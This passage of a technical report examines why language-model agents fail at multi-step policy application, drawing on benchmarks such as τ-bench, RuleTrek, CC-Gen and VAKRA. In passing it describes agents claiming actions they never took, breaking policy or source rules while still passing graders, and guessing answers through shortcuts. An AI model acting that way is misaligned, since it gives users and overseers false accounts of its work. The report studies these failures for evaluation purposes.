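# Multi-step rule application in language-model agents: why finding a policy, computing a value and acting on it can fail

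## What must an agent do to apply a written rule?

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works towards a goal over many turns by calling software tools and reading what they return. A typical use is customer support, where the agent looks up an order, changes a flight or issues a refund. Like human staff with a manual, the agent must follow a policy, which is a set of written rules contained in its instructions or in documents it can open.

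Acting on a policy takes several steps. The agent must find the clause that governs the case, collect the facts the clause depends on, often compute a value that no record states, compare that value with the condition, and then take or withhold an action. Most of these steps need the result of an earlier one, so a mistake near the start can make the outcome wrong even if the agent does everything else correctly. Since 2024, researchers have built tests to measure how often agents fail at this work and at which step.

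### How an agent works

*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the language model directs the process and chooses its own tools. It calls a system a "workflow" if program code sets the steps in advance.

A model produces only text, so it cannot look anything up or change anything by itself. To do either, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software for an operation such as a database lookup, a calculation or a booking. The call names the tool and gives its input values. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps. An application sends the model a request with a list of tools, the model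 replies with a tool call, the application runs it, the application sends back the output, and the model either answers or makes another call. Many current models also write out some reasoning between calls about what the last result implies and what to do next. An agent repeats this cycle until it has no more calls to make.

Ordinary software carries out the model's request and can reject one that breaks a rule. Often it contains no such check, so a rule the model misreads can result in a wrong booking.

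The instructions, policy, tool descriptions, conversation, tool results and reply in progress must all fit in the context window, which is the text the model can draw on at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives sizes of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but warns that accuracy and recall decline as it fills. A policy can therefore fit in the window and still be hard to use.

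### One clause, five steps

In this invented example, a clinic's policy is to admit adults to its weight programme if they have a body-mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, or of 27 or more if they also have a weight-related condition. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A privacy rule lets staff open a patient's list of diagnoses only when the decision depends on it. A patient writes to ask for a place. She weighs 82 kg, is 1.72 m tall and has hypertension (high blood pressure), which counts as weight-related under the policy.

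An agent that handles this well first searches the clinic's documents for the admission clause. The clause mentions BMI, so the agent looks up the patient's weight and height and computes 82 / 1.72² = 27.7. The clause can be satisfied in two ways, one with a BMI threshold of 30 and the other with a threshold of 27 plus a qualifying diagnosis. Her BMI is too low for the first but high enough for the second, so the agent checks her list of diagnoses. It finds hypertension, concludes that she qualifies and sends the tool call that enrols her.

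The BMI here is a derived quantity, meaning that no record contains it and the agent must compute it from recorded facts before applying the rule. It also determines what the agent must look up next. At a BMI of 31 the patient would qualify without any diagnosis, and at 26 she would not qualify even with one. Hypertension matters only between these cases, so the agent cannot tell whether to check for it until it has computed the BMI.

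The work divides into five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | Correct result | Example of an error | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rule | The clause with both limbs | The agent stops reading after "30 or more" | It refuses her |
| Gather the facts | 82 kg and 1.72 m; later, hypertension | It takes a weight of 77 kg from an old visit, which gives a BMI of 26.0 | It refuses her |
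| Compute the value | 27.7 | It doubles the height instead of squaring it and gets 23.8 | It refuses her |
| Compare with the condition | The 27 limb admits her | It treats both limbs as compulsory | It refuses her |
| Act | One enrolment call | It tells her she has a place but never sends the call | She arrives to find no enrolment |

Four of these five errors lead to the same refusal, so someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the agent needs a better search tool, a calculator or a clearer policy.

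This is a reason to test the steps separately, as *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does with 240 tasks in six domains, including tax, procurement and cybersecurity. One setting tests rule identification, in which the agent has to find the rules that govern the case in the original documents, with their exceptions and prerequisites, and state how they depend on one another. Another tests rule application, in which the agent receives the correct rules and has to work out the answer from facts scattered over several files. A third setting combines the two. In the clinic example, finding the clause is identification, while gathering, computing and comparing are part of application. Enrolling the patient is a further step, since an agent can reach the right decision and still fail to carry it out.

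### Dependent steps and dependency depth

A dependent step is a step the agent cannot do correctly without the result of an earlier one. Some studies call it a hop. In the clinic example, the agent needs the clause to know which measurements to look up, the measurements to compute the BMI, and the BMI to make the comparison. The result of the comparison both permits and requires the agent to open the diagnoses. The agent then uses the diagnoses to decide whether the part of the clause with the threshold of 27 applies, and therefore what to do.

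Dependency depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in a task. For this patient it is six: look up the measurements, compute, compare, open the diagnoses, decide on the 27 limb, enrol. Finding the clause starts the chain but does not count, because it depends on nothing earlier. Looking up weight and height counts as one step, because neither lookup depends on the other. Under the same policy, the depth is four for a patient with a BMI of 31. It would also be four for the patient with hypertension if the clinic dropped its privacy rule, because the agent could then fetch the same information with her diagnoses and measurements together.

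Depth is thus different from the number of rules. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) separates the two in its RuleWorld benchmark. The benchmark's parallel tasks require up to eight rules in one question, while its multi-hop tasks use the conclusion of one step as the premise of the next.

Studies also count depth in different units. Yuan and colleagues draw the rules of each task as a graph, with arrows for the relations between them, and measure depth as the longest path along the arrows. The average depth is 2.69 arrows, with domain averages ranging from 1.55 in cybersecurity to 4.10 in tasks about the database system PostgreSQL. This count excludes lookups and arithmetic. Treated as a single rule, the clinic's admission clause would have a depth of zero, although acting on it takes six dependent steps. The same depth may therefore involve much more work in one study than in another.

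### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, was the first widely used test of agents that must follow a policy document. It gives an agent a policy in its instructions, tools that read and change a database, and a customer to serve. A second language model plays the customer from a script the agent cannot see. The retail domain has 115 tasks in which customers cancel, modify, return or exchange orders. The airline domain has 50 tasks about booking, changing and cancelling flights and about compensation.

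One of the airline examples resembles the clinic case. A customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids changes to basic economy but lets any customer cancel within 24 hours of booking. The reservation was made at 18:00 on 14 May, and the current time is 15:00 on 15 May. The booking's age, a derived quantity, is 21 hours, so the agent may offer to cancel the booking and book a new flight. Just over three hours later, the 24-hour rule would no longer allow the cancellation, but the cancellation tool would still accept the request. The agent's calls reach the database through an interface, the API, and according to the policy "the API does not check these for the agent".

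The airline domain tests rule-following more than the retail domain does. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions, the success rate of GPT-4o, the strongest model in their trials, fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail and from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain. An agent can infer most of the retail rules from common sense, but it can't infer an airline's baggage allowances for each membership tier that way.

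Those scores are out of date. In a 2026 update, Sierra reported that frontier models routinely score above 80% in both domains. Sierra's 2026 version of the benchmark, *τ³-Bench*, also makes the rule harder to find by adding a banking domain in which the agent must search 698 documents for the policy that applies.

### What counts as success

A grader can check the agent's final answer, the final state of a database, or the steps the agent took. The final answer is the easiest to check, but an agent's statement that it has done something is weak evidence that it has. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome to check is whether the reservation exists.

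τ-bench checks the database. At the end of a conversation, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and also looks for required facts, such as a refund amount, in the agent's messages. Both must be right. This is strict grading: a trial succeeds only if every criterion is met. The method is fast and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

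In the clinic example, this can happen with a calculation. Suppose the agent forgets to square the height and gets 82 / 1.72 = 47.7. It enrols the patient under the rule's BMI-30 condition without opening her diagnoses. The agent's answer and the resulting database are both correct. But the same error would give 34.9 for a patient of the same height who weighs 60 kg, and the agent would enrol that patient too, even though their true BMI is 20.3.

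Such passes seem to be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how three models reached their successes on τ-bench and found procedural faults in 27% to 78% of those successes, depending on the model and domain. The faults included broken rules, but also false statements about the policy and ignored customer requests. The exact shares deserve some caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, though the researchers also checked 131 cases by hand.

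Graders can inspect the steps directly. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which added a telecom domain, lists action matching as one possible criterion. It requires every action in the reference solution to appear in the record of the conversation. This catches skipped actions but can fail an agent that reached the goal by another legitimate route. A language model can judge the record more flexibly but less consistently. In practice, the grade often still depends on the final state. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, has a model score policy compliance but gives that score zero weight.

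All these methods assume that the policy has one correct reading, which is not always true. The airline policy bars flight changes in basic economy but allows every customer to change cabin. It does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps affecting seven of the 50 airline tasks. The τ³-bench maintainers revised 29 of the 50 and set opposite answers for two tasks that depend on the upgrade question. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports 24 tasks with known faults in grading or specification. A failure on the original airline tasks is therefore weaker evidence against an agent than it seems.

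### One trial or several

The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next because a model's output varies. Pass@1 is the share of single trials that succeed. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures consistency as the share of tasks on which all k repeated trials succeed.

Suppose two agents each try two tasks four times. Agent A succeeds in all four trials of one task and two of the four trials of the other. Agent B succeeds in three of the four trials of each task. Both succeed in six of eight trials, so both have a pass@1 of 75%. Pass^4 is the share of tasks an agent solves in all four trials, which is 50% for A and zero for B. When k is smaller than the number of trials, Yao and colleagues compute pass^k by taking every possible set of k trials of a task, finding the share of sets in which every trial succeeded, and averaging that share over tasks. This gives a pass^2 of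 58% for A and 50% for B.

If every task had the same chance of success, pass^k would be that chance raised to the power k. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three trials. In the τ-bench runs of Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 had a success rate of 79% in retail and a pass^4 of 58%, where equal chances would give 39%. In the airline domain, its success rate was 60% and its pass^4 was 44%, where equal chances would give 13%. GPT-5 must therefore solve some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. It may fail a task repeatedly because it gets the same step wrong on every attempt or because the task is faulty, and the airline domain is known to contain many faulty tasks.

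## Does performance fall as more steps depend on one another?

Scores usually fall as tasks involve more steps. Since October 2025, researchers have reported results by the number or depth of steps on five benchmarks, and longer or deeper tasks scored lower in almost every comparison. It is harder to tell whether dependence between steps causes the fall, because tasks with longer chains usually also have more rules to find, more text to read and more values to get right, any of which could lower scores.

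### RuleTrek: rules from real documents

RuleTrek, published in October 2026, most closely resembles policy work. Yuan and colleagues built its 240 tasks from rules in real sources, including tax software, the PostgreSQL manual, security standards and a Dungeons & Dragons rulebook. A language model extracted the rules as a graph, wrote a small case for each rule, and merged the cases one at a time into a scenario spread over several files. Human experts checked the graph and every stage of the merging, and solved the finished questions to make sure each had exactly one answer.

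The agent can search and open files in a folder, and it can run code. It is given the same scenarios and questions in all three settings: identification, application (where it receives the correct rules as a graph) and end to end, which combines the two.

Scoring differs between settings. For identification, a second language model acts as judge and gives partial credit, averaging one score for the rules and one for the relations. In the other two settings, a program first checks the answer, and a wrong answer scores zero. If the answer is right, the judge rates the agent's facts, use of rules, calculations and supporting argument from 0 to 100, and the score is the average of these ratings. An agent that gets 60% of answers right, with an average rating of 90 on those, would score 54. In these two settings, the share of correct answers is therefore at least as high as the score.

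OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest of the 11 models in all three settings, with 62.47% for identification, 60.43% for application and 55.29% end to end. The lowest end-to-end score was 26.97%, from Gemini-2.5-Flash. The identification scores are not comparable with the others because they include partial credit. An agent that finds 11 of 12 rules gets most of the credit for identification, but it may get the answer wrong without the missing rule and receive no end-to-end credit.

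The scores fell steeply as the rule graphs grew. Averaged over the 11 models, the end-to-end score was 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules and 23.6 on tasks with at least 14. When tasks were grouped by depth, counted in arrows between rules, the average was 62.3 at a depth of at most one and 26.4 at a depth of at least five.

None of the 11 models is from Anthropic, and OpenAI models wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues had models from two other companies rescore the same answers, the ranking hardly changed. That makes a biased judge unlikely, but the scenarios themselves may still suit OpenAI's models.

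### Why supplying the rules helped so little

Agents did only a little better when they were given the correct rules, which suggests that finding the rules was not their main difficulty. In the seven-model comparison that Yuan and colleagues highlight, the application score, for which agents received the rules, was 3.79 to 8.15 points above the end-to-end score. Across all 11 models, the gain ranged from 2.74 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 10.10 for GPT-6-Luna.

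Yet rule selection was the most common cause of failure. Yuan and colleagues traced each of GPT-6.1-Sol's failed end-to-end runs to its earliest decisive error. In 54.9% of them, the agent had the relevant material but chose a wrong or incomplete set of rules, or missed an exception.

Both findings can be true because a run can contain more than one error that would make the answer wrong, and this method counts only the earliest. Suppose an agent picks the wrong tax rule and would also have misread a date two steps later. The method counts the run as a rule-selection failure, but even with the right rule, the agent would misread the date and get the answer wrong.

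GPT-6.1-Sol fell 44.7 points short of a perfect end-to-end score. If wrong answers accounted for the whole shortfall, rule selection was the first error in about 25% of all runs. Supplying the rules raised the score by 5.1 points, so on balance it fixed only about a fifth of those runs. In the rest, something else must have gone wrong even with the correct rules. Some of those failures may still have involved a kind of selection, because the graph lists exceptions and branches but the agent must work out which ones the facts trigger.

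Supplying the rules corrected Qwen3.8-Flash's answer in one of the tax cases. The taxpayer has a short-term loss of $5,000 and a long-term gain of $35,000, and the rules require combining the two before any later step. Working from the original files, the model found the later rules but not this one. It used the loss alone as the net result, carried that value through the worksheet and calculated a tax of $16,564. With the rules supplied, it computed a net gain of $30,000 and the correct tax of $15,644, in six steps instead of 15.

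In one case from the game domain, giving the agent the rules would not have helped, because it already had them. A protective spell keeps a character alive the first time an injury would reduce them to zero hit points, and then it ends. Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule but kept the spell active after its first use. It therefore concluded that the character survived two more injuries and that a later attempt at revival had no effect. In fact, the character had died and the revival succeeded. The agent ran further checks without finding the mistake and finished after 57 steps with a score of zero.

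### Depth, number of rules and domain

In both cases, one early error spoiled the steps that depended on it. Dependence could lower scores in this way, but this does not show that it explains the fall from 62.3 to 26.4, because deep tasks also have more rules. A path of five arrows, for example, needs at least six rules. Across RuleTrek's six domains, average depth and average number of rules have a correlation of 0.94.

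The domains also differ greatly in difficulty, and depth does not explain the differences. The table lists the domains from shallowest to deepest, with scores from Yuan and colleagues. The last column shows the average end-to-end score across all 11 models.

| Domain | Mean depth | Mean number of rules | GPT-6.1-Sol, rules supplied | GPT-6.1-Sol, end to end | All models, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
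| Cybersecurity | 1.55 | 7.05 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 37.9 |
| Games | 1.82 | 5.56 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 60.5 |
| Procurement | 2.43 | 8.74 | 43.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Software policy | 2.78 | 7.68 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| Tax | 3.67 | 12.21 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 69.3 |
| PostgreSQL | 4.10 | 13.90 | 25.2 | 25.5 | 16.2 |

The two deepest domains have the highest and the lowest scores. Tax tasks are deeper than procurement tasks and involve more rules, yet GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86 on tax and 27 on procurement. Across the six domains, the correlation between depth and average score is only −0.14. Six domains are too few to rule out that depth lowers scores, but the results show that agents can handle fairly deep chains of rules in some domains.

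Agents may score lower on procurement than on tax partly because of how the rules are written. Many of the tax rules come from the source code of tax calculators, where each quantity has a name and each formula states its inputs, and the agents could run code. The procurement rules come from a data standard in which an agent must work out which extension and which type of object a record falls under before it can check any field. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Difficulty finding the rules does not fully explain the gap, since GPT-6.1-Sol scored 43 points lower on procurement than on tax even when it received the rules.

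Differences between domains could produce much of the apparent effect of depth. The deepest tasks probably come mostly from PostgreSQL and tax. If every task were as hard as the average for its domain, the score on a group with four PostgreSQL tasks for every tax task would be about 27. The actual score on the deepest tasks was 26.4, so a fall of this size could occur even if depth made no difference within either domain.

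The evidence on the number of rules is firmer. Tasks with at most three rules scored 76.5 on average, higher than the average in any domain, including tax at 69.3. The mix of domains therefore cannot fully explain the high score, and tasks with few rules must be easier than other tasks within at least one domain. RuleTrek thus supports the claim that agents do worse when more rules interact, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that chain length has a separate effect.

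To isolate the effect of depth, researchers would need tasks that differ in almost nothing else. In the clinic example, removing the privacy rule reduces the depth from six to four. Replacing it with an equally long rule about billing records would keep the patient, the admission clause, the facts and the amount of text the same. If agents then succeeded more often, the most likely reason would be that fewer steps depended on one another.

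### CC-Gen: nesting the conditions

CC-Gen comes closer to such a controlled comparison because a program writes its policies and can vary one property at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* to find out which properties make a policy hard to follow.

The policies are deliberately meaningless, so the agent can't fall back on common sense as it can with a shop's returns policy. They refer to records with names such as "profile-2-10" and define tasks by formulas, such as counting how many of four values (two fields of a record and two constants) are above 50. The agent looks up a record, follows its references to other records, computes the values and sends them in a call that completes the task.

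The two settings that matter most are the workflow level and the task level. The workflow level is how deeply the if-else rules behind a value are nested, so at level three the agent must resolve three nested conditions. The task level sets both the number of kinds of task in a policy and the number of computed values each task requires. A policy at level 12 therefore defines 12 kinds of task, each requiring 12 computed values. A trial succeeds only if the whole sequence of calls is correct.

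The table gives the success rates of two of the five models, in percent.

| Model | Nesting of rules | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 8 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 1 | 83 | 82 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 2 | 79 | 62 | 47 | 25 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 3 | 68 | 53 | 42 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 84 | 75 | 71 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 58 | 35 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 64 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

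Deeper nesting lowered Qwen-3-32B's success rate at every task count, and by more as the policies grew. Going from one level of nesting to three lowered it by 15 points with three tasks and by 60 points with 12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to zero with 12 tasks. With three tasks, however, it did slightly better at three levels of nesting than at two.

Qwen-3-32B's fall from 71% to 11% at 12 tasks could result from a smaller fall in accuracy per value, from about 97% to about 83%. This assumes that the 12 values succeed or fail independently, so that their accuracies multiply.

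Adding databases, another kind of complexity, lowered performance only slightly when the rules stayed simple. In a separate trial with the smaller Qwen-3-8B, Liu and colleagues raised the number of databases from three to ten, and the success rate fell from 91% to 88%.

This is better evidence than RuleTrek's that the structure of rules matters, since the subject and style of the policy stay the same. But it does not isolate dependence, because each extra level of nesting also makes the policy longer and adds comparisons. Nested conditions are also not quite the same as dependent lookups. An agent can fetch every field before working through nested conditions, whereas the clinic's agent may not open the diagnoses until it knows the BMI.

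The numbers are also rough. All the results come from single runs, and two of the experiments gave different results for nominally the same setting. With five tasks and one level of nesting, Qwen-3-8B succeeded in 59% of trials in the main experiment and 85% in the preliminary one.

The models are old, too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and Qwen-3 from early 2025, and the peer-reviewed version by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reports the same scores for the same five models. With five tasks and one level of nesting, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 7% of the time, while Qwen-3-32B, the next generation at the same size, succeeded 82% of the time. The success rates therefore don't show how well current models would handle these policies. Current models may follow the same pattern of decline, perhaps starting at deeper nesting, but these results can't establish whether they do.

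### Questions about health records

Newer models show a milder decline in a medical study. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) used 301 questions that clinicians had written about patient records at Stanford. Each question had a step count from one to four, fixed before any model answered. The models received part of the record as text and had to answer concisely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes a repeat run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 received four times as much of each record.

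| Steps | Example of a question | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude, four times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which allergies does the patient have? | 111 | 30.6 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| 2 | Was the white blood cell count high on admission? | 46 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 19.6 |
| 3 | Do guidelines make the patient eligible for extra breast cancer screening? | 42 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| 4 | What did all the specialists advise, and what is unresolved? | 102 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 14.7 |

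Each additional step multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 0.80 for GPT-5.4, and both trends are statistically significant. The older GPT-4o declined more steeply, from 37.8% to 14.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also got most of the one-step questions wrong, so something other than the number of steps caused a large share of their errors.

Missing text may have lowered scores on four-step questions. Basu limited each record to 8,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, although the models could have read far more. This shortened about 95% of the records. If four-step questions draw on facts from all over a record, losing text would hurt them most.

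Basu offers two replies. The first is a check of whether the shortened records still contained words from the clinicians' answers. At least one such word was present for 79% of one-step questions and for 93% to 95% of the others, which suggests that the cut did not put the harder questions at a disadvantage. This test is weak because a long answer has more words that could match by chance, and a single matching word does not make a question answerable. When the test required 30% of the words, 44% of one-step questions and 39% of four-step questions passed. By that measure, most questions at both ends of the scale lacked much of the material they needed. A further check that compared sentences by meaning also showed no steady decline with the number of steps.

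The run with four times the text gives a stronger reason to doubt that the cut alone explains the decline. If it did, restoring some of the text should have reduced the decline. Instead, the decline got slightly steeper, and accuracy rose at none of the four step counts. The run does not explain the low accuracy on one-step questions, which stayed at 30.6%. The needed facts may still have been beyond the first 32,000 characters, or the longer text may have made the relevant entries harder to find.

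The kinds of error also make it hard to attribute the results to reasoning alone. Most wrong answers were omissions, which included refusals and empty or irrelevant replies. Omissions made up 52% of Claude's answers to one-step questions and 73% of its answers to four-step questions. The grading counts declining to answer as an error even when a fact is missing from the text and declining is the right response. Answers in which the model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion reached 19% at three steps but were only about 4% at four.

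Four-step questions also differed in type. About four in five asked the model to write something, usually a summary, and the automated judge was strict about completeness. In one case the physicians reviewed, the model had named one of five recommended cancer screenings. A summary with five required items is a longer task than a lookup, but the items need not depend on one another.

Basu's best evidence against this objection comes from a single type of question. Among questions that asked for a comparison, accuracy fell from 50% at two steps to 27% at three and 20% at four. The difference between lookups and summaries can't affect this result, but it is based on only 66 questions.

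Claude also did very little reasoning, even when Basu allowed it to reason before answering. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, it used an average of 70 on one-step questions and 136 on four-step questions. Its accuracy fell about as steeply as without reasoning, but this is weak evidence about models that reason at length. A run with a limit of 16,000 tokens was also inconclusive, because Claude still used fewer than 200 on average and 122 of the 301 questions timed out. o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, provided a better test. It used about 740 tokens on one-step questions and 1,430 on four-step questions, and its accuracy still fell from 36.9% to 18.6%.

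The step counts are approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, and its labels matched the majority view of three physicians on 47 of 50 sampled questions. The physicians agreed only moderately with one another, mostly because they disagreed about whether a question took two steps or three.

The study tested the models on question answering, not as agents. They made no tool calls, could not open another part of the record when a fact was missing, and took no action. An agent with access to the whole record might avoid many of the omissions, but it would have more chances to make mistakes while searching.

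### Longer chains of tool calls

Most tests of tool use have too few steps to show what happens on long tasks. *The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the reference solutions of six earlier benchmarks and found that 55% to 100% of the tasks in each were simple chains. The average number of steps ranged from 1.7 to about five.

Simple chains, where every step uses the result of the one before, also make it impossible to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of depth, because adding a step always increases both. Tasks that branch allow the two effects to be separated, because an agent can carry out several steps side by side and combine the results later.

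Kim and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with much longer tasks, 800 sequential and 600 branching. The agent follows a series of riddles through Wikipedia, looks up facts, passes them to tools such as a map service, and combines the results into a single digit. The sequential tasks average 15 stops and the branching ones 22.

Accuracy on the sequential tasks fell steadily as the number of stops increased. GPT-5.4-mini, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, solved 40.2% of tasks with three to eight stops, 32.6% of those with 15 to 20 and 17.4% of those with 27 to 40. The longest group had only 23 tasks, and guessing would solve 10% of tasks at any length.

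Much of this fall came from agents failing to reach the pages they needed. The stronger model, GPT-5.4, visited 89% of the required pages on the easiest sequential tasks and 37% on the hardest. The share of tool sequences for which it called all the right tools fell less, from 83% to 49%. The harder tasks also had facts that were more difficult to extract, and every task had the same ten-minute limit, so length may not explain the whole fall.

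The branching tasks gave the opposite result. GPT-5.4 solved 26.0% of the easiest tasks and 35.9% of the hardest, and the other agents also scored higher on the hardest tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. On the hardest branching tasks, 88% of the correct answers came from runs in which the agent had visited less than 30% of the required pages. In one task with 35 stops, the agent opened about one of the 11 required pages. It used the wording of the riddles to work out which places to look up on the map, and computed most of the intermediate values from there.

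A designer can therefore count many more steps than an agent has to take. The same could happen with a policy. If an agent can guess a customer's membership tier from the conversation, it does not need the lookup that the designer counted as a step.

VAKRA, a benchmark from IBM, makes it harder for agents to pass by using such shortcuts. Before grading an answer, its evaluation program reruns the agent's tool calls and checks whether they retrieved all the information that the reference solution retrieved. The agent may make different calls from the reference solution, but it cannot pass by guessing the answer.

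VAKRA also varies the number of steps while keeping the type of tool constant. *Inside VAKRA* (2026), IBM's account of the benchmark, describes 869 questions from 38 subject areas, which take one to five steps each and all use the same collection of specialised lookup tools. It reports that every model did best on one-step questions, worse on two-step questions and worst on questions with three or more. The later research paper, *VAKRA* (2026), puts the loss at over 50% as depth increases. However, these questions are chains, so depth rises with the number of steps and the result cannot separate their effects.

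In the paper's other comparison, the best model answered 70.4% of one-step questions with the specialised tools and 50% to 51% of questions that required it to combine general-purpose ones. This comparison is less useful for judging the effect of the number of steps, because the kind of tool changed too, and the general-purpose tools have many more parameters to fill in.

Some of the hardest questions add a written rule about which sources the agent may use. One such rule requires the agent to answer questions about technology from documents alone, even if a database tool is available. *Inside VAKRA* reports that all but one of the models did clearly worse when the rule barred the source best suited to the question. Some models broke the rule, while others followed it but failed to find enough information elsewhere. On questions with no answer, scores in *VAKRA* were as low as 2.4%.

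## Why can a model manage each step and still fail the whole task?

A model can fail the whole task partly because a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of error over many steps. A step can also be harder inside a larger task than on its own, and then the model does worse on the whole task than its scores on the separate steps imply. Making each step more accurate solves the first problem but may not solve the second.

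### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task has k steps that must all be right, and the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ. The whole task then succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a three-step task 86% of the time, a 10-step task 60% and a 20-step task 36%.

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Length at which success drops below half |
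|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If every step has accuracy p, the success rate on the whole task falls to s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% adds only four percentage points on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks about five times as long at the same success rate.

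The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents break all three assumptions. Multiplying the step probabilities is still exact if each one is the chance of getting that step right within the task, given that all earlier steps went right. Multiplying scores from steps tested separately can be misleading.

### Working backwards from CC-Gen

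We can also use the same arithmetic to estimate the accuracy of each step from a success rate, as in the earlier estimate for CC-Gen's tasks with 12 values. The table gives the accuracy per value that would produce each success rate that Liu and colleagues report for Qwen-3-32B. These accuracies are inferences that assume independent errors, and they count every mistake, including a wrong lookup, as an error in a value.

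| Nesting of rules | 3 values | 5 values | 8 values | 12 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | 92% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| 3 | 88% | 88% | 90% | 83% |

Deeper nesting made each value harder to get right, regardless of how many values the task had. The fall in the last column would lower the success rate by only 14 points on a task with one value, so the success rate collapsed at 12 values only because each value was harder and there were many of them.

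The figures in each row would be equal if errors were independent and longer policies were no harder to use, but they are only roughly equal. At one level of nesting, the success rate with three values was 83%, which implies 47% with 12 values, yet the model achieved 71%. Perhaps some of its errors are equally likely however many values the task has. At three levels, the model did worse than implied, achieving 11% rather than 21%. Each rate comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

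### Better and worse than the product

When errors cluster in certain tasks, an agent completes long tasks more often than its average accuracy per step suggests. For example, if half of all tasks are easy, with perfect accuracy at every step, and half are hard, with 90% accuracy at every step, the average is 95%. Over 20 steps, 95% accuracy on every task would give a 36% success rate. But the agent completes all the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, so it succeeds 56% of the time.

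*CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out how the running time of a multi-stage program grows with the size of its input. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 68.8% of one-stage questions and 35.0% of ten-stage questions correctly. If it had needed to get every stage right, with an independent 68.8% chance at each, it would have answered only about 2% of the ten-stage questions correctly. One likely reason it did better is that the stage whose running time grows fastest determines how fast the total grows, so a mistake about another stage often leaves the answer unchanged. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the same calculation predicts. Its accuracy fell from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two, compared with a predicted 29%, and nearly all its failures at two or more stages came from running out of time.

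Success on a long chain of tool calls can also be lower than the product of the success rates on its parts. FuncBenchGen, a benchmark from Megagon Labs, gives a model artificial functions but hides which ones feed into which, so the model must work out what to call and in what order. According to the lab's *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*, GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If a 20-function task were as hard as four five-function tasks in a row, GPT-5 would have solved about 28%, so individual calls seem to have been harder in the longer tasks.

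The benchmark's paper, *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), comes close to the controlled comparison of depth that RuleTrek could not provide. With the number of needed functions fixed at ten, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of tasks with a dependency depth of one and under 30% of those with depths between four and eight. The number of calls alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, and the implied accuracy per call fell from about 99% to below 89%.

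The branching of the tasks also changed with depth. At a depth of one, all the other functions feed directly into the last one, while the deepest tasks form a single chain. GPT-5 did slightly better on tasks that formed a single chain, or nearly did, than on tasks with depths of five to seven, which have more branches. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in working out the order of the calls.

### The compositionality gap

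Researchers can measure how often a model manages each step but fails the whole task by testing it on the steps separately and on the combined question. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions the model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets every step right. Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts.

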